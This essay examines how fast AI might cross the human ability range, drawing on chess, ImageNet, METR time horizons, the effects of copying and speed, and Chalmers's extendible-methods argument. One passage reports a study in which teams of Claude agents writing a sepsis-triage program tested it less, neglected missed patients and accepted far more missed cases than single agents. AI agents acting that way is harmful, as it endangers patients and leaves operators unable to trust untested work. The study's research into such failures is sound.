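Image recognition is the exception. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at the category of a photograph. Five untrained people who took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median error rate of 19 per cent. The better of two trained annotators in an earlier study had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The best program's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010, 15.3 in 2012 and 4.5 in 2015. Few people practise labelling photographs, so one annotator sets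 a low standard for the best human performance, and programs might have taken longer to beat a real champion. But image classifiers had already spent at least 14 years below the level of the untrained volunteers. Bostrom predicted this pattern of slow progress up to the human range and fast progress through it.

Machines crossed the human range in other games more slowly than on ImageNet but faster than in chess. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, puts backgammon at about two decades, and AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, machines took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beyond the best one, and AI Impacts guesses that the full range would have taken at least a decade. Robots' poor results on household tasks suggest that they have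 yet to cross the human range in handling objects.

### Would a crossing take as long today?

The chess record comes from a period when computing power grew much more slowly than AI developers' resources do now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold each year for six decades. Over 49 years, that is about 29 doublings. Grace estimates that each doubling adds 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program's rating, so cheaper hardware could account for between two fifths and four fifths of the climb from 800 to 2902.

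Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) now grows about tenfold a year. The growth comes from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. At that rate, 29 doublings take less than nine years.

A general system might also benefit more from each doubling than a chess program does. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points. Grace calls the correlations behind this estimate problematic, but at 300 points per doubling, the whole climb would need only seven doublings, or about two years of growth at the current rate. The same stretch of the human range could therefore take 49 years, nine years or two, depending on how fast computation grows and how well a system uses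 it.

### Why the measurements and the intuition disagree

Alexander wrote his essay in 2017 because he found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing. He accepts that harmful mutations make people differ, but thinks this doesn't explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person.

One of Alexander's alternatives is that people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks such as chess. He compares a chess player to a child whose expensive gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A poor player applies very little of the brain's power to the game, and a master applies much more. The speed with which machines crossed the human range on ImageNet fits this idea, since brains evolved to recognise objects and even untrained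 people do it well. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample. It depends on vision and movement, which are ancient abilities, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

Machines may only appear to linger at the human level, because they are far above it in some parts of a task and far below it in others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes badly with ice or with animals on the road. Alexander is puzzled that the average of these strengths and weaknesses so often falls within the narrow range of human variation. A reader offered a good answer. People only stage contests when both sides have a chance, so nobody holds a spreadsheet competition between people and computers.

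Alexander's boldest suggestion is that Hofstadter was right, and people are so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room for people to differ. If a mouse scored 10 on some common scale, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200, the village idiot could score 50 and the average person 100. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie within the human range. Evolution can produce such an outcome, since two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do.

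Alexander's evidence from brain size is ambiguous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander treats the two gaps as roughly equal. But the largest human brain was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest was at least twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

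Matthew Barnett thinks that both sides have confused learning ability with competence. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, he points out that Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since the age of five, so a fair comparison would be with someone who had practised as much. People read and listen at similar speeds, and hardly anyone becomes an expert without long practice, so Barnett concludes that human learning ability varies little even though competence varies enormously. When people can't learn calculus however hard they try, he borrows Grace's explanation that they have a "broken part".

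The history of literacy gives his view some support. About 15 per cent of people in Western Europe could read 400 years ago, and a literate person of the time might have guessed that only 20 or 30 per cent were capable of learning, when in fact almost everyone was. But this doesn't show that nearly everyone could learn to do physics like Einstein.

If Barnett is right, the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range include the decades researchers spent inventing methods that could learn or calculate well enough. Once they had a good method, a self-taught program could go from random moves to superhuman play within one training run. Such a program learns less from each game than a person does, but it can play far more games. AlphaGo took about 100 million games to reach the strength of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. A research field may therefore spend decades in the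 human range while an individual system passes through it very quickly.

### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

Recent models have improved quickly on tests designed to be extremely hard. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best score on their full set of expert-level questions from many disciplines was 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

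It is hard to say how much of the human range this covers. No one person has the knowledge to answer questions across so many fields, so a score of 8 per cent did not put a system at the level of a weak human performer. The exam's makers had also rejected questions that the models of the time could answer, which pushed the first scores down. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that test scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

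METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in hours of human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not necessarily work for four hours itself, and it may fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

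The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found tenfold annual growth, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

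These horizons have become harder to measure. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the tasks are too short to show the length at which it would fail half the time. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. But having experts spend days on each task is expensive, and a program can't check the answer when success is a matter of judgment.

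Models also did worse on open-ended tasks. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend in horizons therefore can't be assumed to hold for the rest of office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

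A time horizon also doesn't show where a model falls in the human range, because a weak programmer may be unable to do a task that takes an expert 27 hours, however long they have. Mathematics is a better comparison with chess. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 earned 4 of the 10 points for mathematics in 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 models were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve. Models made that crossing in less than four years, far faster than in chess but far slower than Bostrom's "few moments".

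### Room above the human level

Chess programs kept improving after they had surpassed every human player, and biology gives us reasons to expect that machines could exceed us in other abilities too. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts. Engineers can use far more energy and material than evolution could. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, though this doesn't make it 50 million times as capable.

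Evolution also had little time to adapt us to science. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky suggests that brains evolved for hunting and arguing over shares of the meat, and is amazed that Einstein could do physics with one. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers, despite having trillions of synapses.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concludes that humans are roughly the least intelligent animals capable of building a global community, according to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. If a somewhat less intelligent ancestor could have built a civilisation, it would probably have done so earlier. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species to cross that threshold were also close to the highest possible intelligence.

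Even the existing design may have room for improvement. In the mutation example above, the average person carries 100 harmful mutations that cost 1.5 IQ points each. If the effects add up, someone with none of them would be 150 points above average, or ten standard deviations. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. He admits that this sounds absurd. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far outside the observed range.

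*How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative essay, questions the comparison with animals behind much of this optimism. People can go to space and chimpanzees can't, but people also have language, which lets them exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations. If language explains most of our advantage, we may otherwise be only slightly more intelligent than other apes. Language can only be invented once, so AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". Readers replied that human language is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge, and that machines should be able to do much better.

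### Where the returns could run out

Room to improve is of little use if each improvement is far harder than the last. In an interview that Brundage quotes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might face "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity. People may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than we do but aren't superintelligent.

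Chess shows how such a wall would work. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possible sequence would need 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. A thousand times as much computation would let it look fewer than two moves further. Real programs skip many of these sequences, and their strength depends greatly on how well they do this. One of Alexander's readers suggested that AlphaGo made such a large leap because it wasted no time on obviously terrible lines of play. Exponential growth limits a particular search method, but a better method can sometimes avoid much of the search.

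Some problems may offer no such escape. In the satisfiability problem, a computer must decide whether some combination of true and false values meets a long list of conditions. Every additional variable doubles the number of combinations. *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that even the best program needs exponential time in the worst case unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most researchers think P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how hard satisfiability is.

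These results don't show how close people are to the limit. The essay suggests that the human brain may already be close to the best trade-off between resources and results. A reader's example from AI research makes this hard to believe, at least for science. A paper in 2000 described the benefits of the rectified linear unit, a simple component for neural networks. Researchers ignored it for about a decade, then rediscovered it and had widely adopted it by 2015. A machine that just read all the old papers and tested their ideas would have been well ahead of the human experts. The essay's author replied that any system with limited computing power must ignore most of what it could examine, and will miss things that look obvious later.

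Diminishing returns would also slow machines' crossing of the human range, but not stop it. Genewein and colleagues explain that if each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

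The physical world also limits what intelligence can achieve. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster. Genewein and colleagues stress that even an ASI would not be omnipotent, and they don't assume that one could cure ageing or upload human brains.

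Greater intelligence also does not necessarily bring a proportional increase in power. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a small improvement in intelligence over other apes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism appears in *Superintelligence 8*, replies that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. The value of further intelligence may depend on whether it makes something new possible, as language did.

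In some tasks, the benefits of greater intelligence clearly level off. In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in draughts always ends in a draw. No machine, however intelligent, can beat a player who makes no mistakes, although future machines might get better at exploiting the errors of weaker opponents. Tinsley's six draws with Chinook suggest that the best human player already played almost perfectly. But even experts who are hard to beat can be wrong about the game. For 97 years, experts believed that white would always win from a certain position, and Grayson (2007) reports in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

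## What speed, copying and shared memory add

A machine that reached the median human level in every ability and never improved could still get far more done than a person, because its operators could run it faster, copy it and connect the copies. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. All six grow with computing power, unlike anything comparable in people.

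| Digital advantage | What it allows | The human case |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Reading one book takes hours |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or following more lines of thought at once | The brain's speed is nearly fixed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in view and memorising large parts of the internet | People can hold only a few items in mind at once |
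| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running | A mind stays in one body |
| Exact copying | Duplicating both the program and its memories, and pausing or restoring a copy at will | Training another expert takes years |
| Sharing of experience | Training many copies on what one of them saw and did | People teach through speech and writing |

Copying is the biggest difference from human life. A hospital may wait a decade for a second surgeon as good as its best one, but an operator needs only another computer to copy a program, and the copy starts with everything the original remembers. Second Thoughts points out that a team of such systems would never have to wait for the one member who understands some part of a project, because the operator could clone that member. The systems also wouldn't get tired or ill. The essay guesses that such advantages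 might make AIs several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience.

Sharing experience is harder than copying files. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not give a learner enough information to make good ones. For example, if a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look very ill, and never records how they look, a system trained on the records might conclude that the drug kills people. Present models also keep their weights fixed after release, so copies of the same model can share new experience only by writing it down, at least until developers train the next version.

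A large memory might have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people communicate very slowly compared with how fast their brains work, so they must form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of raw data has less need for such models and may never form them. Training on human text seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

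### How many copies the training machines could run

Training a large model takes so much computing power that the same machines can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Suppose developers trained a model with 10^27 arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines would have performed about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network that uses a trillion weights for each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Dividing the first rate by this number gives about 58 million tokens a second. That is enough for 5.8 million workers running at 10 tokens a second each, around three times the speed of ordinary speech. Because they could work all 168 hours of the week, they would be equivalent to about 24 million people with 40-hour jobs.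 Alternatively, the operator could run 58,000 workers that each think a hundred times faster.

Real hardware would deliver far fewer. During training, the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. When a model is writing, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory each time. A chip that could perform 10^15 operations a second but read only 3 × 10^12 weights a second would perform just 6 × 10^12 operations a second when serving a single conversation, leaving more than 99 per cent of its capacity unused.

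Operators reduce this waste by serving many conversations at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. The imaginary chip would need about 170 conversations to stay fully busy. But for each token, the chip must also read that conversation's own working memory, which grows with the conversation's length, so a chip can run fewer workers on long projects. Very fast workers are also expensive, because serving more conversations at once doesn't speed up any one of them. And many of the tokens would go to private reasoning and failed attempts instead of finished work.

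In DeepMind's imaginary contest, an ASI has to beat tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. If 50,000 experts work for ten years, they put in 500,000 years of labour. In one year, the 5.8 million copies would put in the equivalent of 24 million years. If real hardware could run only 1 per cent as many copies, they would put in about 240,000 years, about half as much as the experts. The copies in this example are only as capable as median workers, so an hour of their work may be worth much less than an hour of an expert's.

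Falling costs would let companies run more copies later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and algorithms last. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that companies may spend much of the saving on larger models or AI research instead of more copies.

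### Waiting for the physical world

Even unlimited labour can't finish a project early if the project has to wait for something else. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose people spend eight years of a ten-year project thinking and two years waiting for cells to grow or factories to deliver parts, so that *p* is 0.8. If a machine thinks 10 times faster, the eight years of thinking shrink to 0.8 years and the project takes 2.8 years, a speed-up of 3.6. At 100 times faster, the speed-up is 4.8. Even with infinitely fast thought, the two years of waiting remain, so faster thinking alone cannot make the project more than five times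 faster.

By the same formula, a machine can't win DeepMind's contest through speed alone on any problem where the experts spend more than a tenth of their time waiting. Second Thoughts illustrates the limit with a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane, and a customer support agent, who can't talk faster than the customer. According to the essay, a million copies of Einstein would be better than one but would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

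The law also weakens an old argument about runaway speed, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes in a short version by Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years when designers work at human speed. If machines take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, because each doubling also speeds up the designers. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite speed. Manufacturing would limit the speedup much earlier. If each new generation of chips also needs five months in a factory, no doubling can take less than five months, however fast the designers think.

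Researchers can sometimes shorten the waiting time by choosing experiments well, so that they need fewer, and by running some side by side or in simulation. If better planning halved the two years of waiting in the example, the maximum speed-up would double to ten. Genewein and colleagues expect more capable systems to need fewer experiments because they plan better, but they also expect researchers to need larger experiments as a field matures. Better planning is a gain in ability rather than speed, so a machine that differs from a median person only in thinking faster may plan no better.

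### The search for an enzyme system

A search for new enzymes shows what many copies can do and where they have to wait. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used copies of Anthropic's model Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Such databases double in size every four years, and experts can't read them all. Conventional software sorts the entries by features that people choose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for.

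The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates came from viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated DNA units sat next to the enzyme's gene, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives the technical report's totals as 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. The training machines in the calculation above could in theory process that many tokens in four seconds.

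Other scientists dispute how new the finding is. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its work but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

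It is also unclear how much people guided Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's scientists with "only high-level direction". According to the technical report, Claude first searched without human intervention, then the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

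If the agents found the repeats independently, they did in less than a day something that had previously taken specialists' attention, and it hardly matters here who was first. The search is much weaker evidence that copies can discover things if the model already knew of the repeats, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The work since the search has been slower. Human scientists do all the laboratory work, and in early October Anthropic still did not know what the system does or whether the enzyme is active.

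### When more agents help

Many copies of a model can divide up a database search well because each can read its own part, and they don't have to agree on anything. Having several copies work on the same question helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Correlated errors limit how much a team can gain from adding agents. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, a standard statistical formula makes *N* agents equivalent to only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, a thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial whether a particular team has a hard limit or would still gain from more members. The Ringelmann effect is the old observation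 that people who pull a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding agents brought diminishing returns in every kind of team, but teams of varied agents reached their limit later than uniform ones. It examined only teams that vote or debate. Human organisations get much of their variety from specialisation, whereas the "specialists" in today's AI teams are often one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train one copy deeply in a specialism and then duplicate it, but they consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together.

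Agents working together also use computation to communicate. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens a team used grew with the square of its size. Performance typically rose to a peak and then fell as agents repeated one another or pursued conflicting lines of reasoning. In logic and abstract algebra, adding agents reduced accuracy, which fell by 27 per cent between one agent and eight with Llama-3.1-70B.

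When every worker reads from every other, the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of workers. If each of the 5.8 million workers in the earlier calculation read a single token from every other worker, the machines would need almost a week to process them all. If only a central coordinator read one token from each worker, they would need a tenth of a second. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that AI organisations could be more centralised than human ones, with a chief executive that can "talk" to every employee and needs few layers of managers. The chief executive would still have to make sense of what it read, and one token from every worker is about forty books of text.

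The widest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. Errors spread more in teams without central checking, and the overhead of teamwork seemed to hurt performance on tasks that required many tools. Teams also added less when a single agent was already good at the task. Llama-3.1-70B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer models may well coordinate better. But if the finding about capable single agents holds for them, they will also gain less from working in teams.

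### Why teams check less

A team of copies can also make different choices from a single copy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single Claude agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

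No program could minimize both missed sepsis cases and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

The teams accepted more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of a single one of the same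 agents, or from a test of the team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The programmers worked on separate modules. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the estimated gap was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the recommender.

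Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

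The experiments used only Claude models. The teams' programs did save money, so the missed cases reflect a choice between two goals more than a lack of skill. Still, the teams were badly organised even though each consisted of copies of one model with no conflicting interests, so exact copying does not remove the need for good organisation.

### Whether speed and numbers count as intelligence

Whether a machine that outperforms a person through speed or numbers is more intelligent depends on the definition. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, and points out that a "speed explosion" could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the other way round. He also mentions Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts advantages in speed, collective size and quality of thought as forms of superintelligence.

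Genewein and colleagues define ASI so that a single one may be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, and find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI.

A puzzle in Second Thoughts shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly flies back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One can find how far the fly travels by summing its ever shorter trips as an infinite series, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered at once and, when someone suggested he knew the trick, said he had simply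 summed the series. Anyone judging only by his answer and how quickly he gave it would have thought he had noticed the shortcut. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among the ten abilities they measure, as human intelligence tests often do.

Running many copies can make up for a lack of insight in a similar way, but only under certain conditions. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem. If 5.8 million copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7 per cent. Someone must then pick out the right answer from millions of wrong ones, which is easy if there is an automatic check but may be hopeless otherwise. The copies must also differ enough in how they approach the problem, because adding more copies doesn't help if they all share a blind spot that keeps them from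 finding the idea.

The best reason to keep Chalmers's distinction is that a crowd of median workers might fail Genewein and colleagues' own test for ASI in any field where progress depends on an idea that none of the workers could have or recognise. The crowd could easily pass on work that divides into millions of small pieces, such as reading every entry in a DNA database. Real systems, however, would not be median at everything. If the first general system is already far above experts in some abilities, as its uneven profile suggests, every copy will have those strengths too.

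## Whether people can directly design a machine far more capable than themselves

Copying a system or speeding it up multiplies abilities it already has, but doesn't explain where abilities above the human level would come from. An old objection is that human designers can't supply them. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

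Lovelace's remark is true of an ordinary program, but it doesn't limit how well the program performs. Someone who knows the rules of long division can write a program that divides faster and more reliably than any person. Deep Blue's engineers programmed it to search through sequences of moves and score the resulting positions. Every move it played in beating Kasparov followed from those instructions, though none of the engineers could play nearly as well as he could.

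Alan Turing made a similar point in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

### Writing a mind and teaching one

Turing also doubted that writing out a whole mind by hand was practical. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years of steady work, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead a child machine, a fairly simple program that learns the rest from a teacher.

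Turing proposed that an experimenter build a child machine, see how well it learned, then try a modified one. He compared this to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the pupil. This answers Lovelace more fully, because the teacher no longer has to know how to order each thing the machine does. In 1959, for example, Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program.

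Researchers have since tried both approaches on a large scale. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in a logical language. Its staff spent more than a thousand person-years writing millions of statements. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became a general intelligence. Today's language models get their common sense from training instead. In 2010 Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he also noted that machine learning and artificial evolution had repeatedly disappointed their pioneers.

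People can directly design machines that far exceed them at arithmetic or chess, where they can state the rules and let the computer apply them billions of times. So far, they have succeeded at general ability only by designing a process that finds the program.

Evolution shows that a process needn't be intelligent to produce intelligence. Chalmers uses this to argue that AI is possible, because if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. One can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce. That would be a reason to doubt that we can repeat what evolution did, but evolution would still be a counterexample to the general principle that a product can't be more intelligent than its maker.

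### The argument from extendible methods

A process that produces a machine as intelligent as an average person might still stop there. Chalmers argues that it wouldn't, because an extendible method (one that is easy to improve) would take people from "AI", at the level of an average human, to "AI+", above any human. The argument runs:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
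2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.

Chalmers says that lines 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so only line 1 needs defending. But line 3 needs slightly more than the definition. A small improvement to a machine of average intelligence gives a machine that is still well below the best people, so the method has to keep working across the whole human range to yield AI+. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross that range. Chalmers's "soon" means within decades, so a crossing that slow would weaken his argument without refuting it, but it would contradict any forecast of AI+ a few months after AI.

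Some methods clearly fail the test. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't get a cleverer child by doing it better, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem. Builders can improve a crude emulation by making it more accurate, but even a perfect emulation of an average person is only as intelligent as that person.

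Unlike emulation, learning doesn't aim to copy a particular existing brain, so the builders can improve the learning algorithm, or let the system learn for longer or from more material. Chalmers thinks artificial evolution can be improved in the same way, and so can direct programming if it ever produced an AI, since programmers can improve almost any program. Line 1 also holds if the first AI is an emulation, as long as the emulation leads to something extendible. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, experiment with changes to them, and use them to find out how thinking works.

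Developers have been extending a learning method for years, as the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 show. But a learning method won't necessarily pass Chalmers's test. Training a network to predict human text partly resembles emulation, and some researchers expect it to stall at the level of the people who wrote the text.

### Could the method stop at our level?

Chalmers allows two ways to resist line 1. One is that human intelligence is already at a peak, either because nothing could be more intelligent than we are or because no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones. The first possibility is hard to believe, given the tight limits on energy and size under which the brain evolved. The second is more plausible, since a brain may be hard to improve by small changes when each part depends on many others, but it applies only to systems like us. A silicon system with a different architecture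 need not be near that peak.

Chalmers also finds it implausible that higher intelligence is possible but our ability to create intelligence ends at exactly the human level. On its face, this would require a coincidence. We can build bridges much taller than ourselves, so it would be odd if we couldn't build minds more intelligent than our own.

Slowing down near the human level would not be a coincidence, however, if the limit depends on the builders' intelligence. The human level would then matter only because humans are the builders. Engineers from a species twice as intelligent as we are might get AI past our level quickly, then slow down near their own. Builders can easily see what is wrong with a machine that is less intelligent than they are. Once it matches them, they may no longer be able to write exam questions that are too hard for it, or tell its brilliant answers from its plausible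 mistakes.

This is a better argument than the two that Chalmers considers, but narrow systems provide evidence against it. For decades, most chess programmers were weaker players than their programs, and the programs improved about as fast after they passed the best human player as before. The programmers could count wins, so they didn't need to understand what made a move good. The slowdown is therefore more likely in work without such a score, such as judging philosophical arguments or choosing a research topic.

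Modern AI systems come from an industry that employs thousands of specialists. If progress slowed near the combined ability of that industry, the resulting machine would already be far more capable than any individual, and not far from DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence. That combined ability rises further as AI systems take over some of the design work.

### Byrnes's simple core

If builders can go beyond the human level, they might do so through one good idea or through many small ones. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues for the first possibility. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. He thinks companies compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

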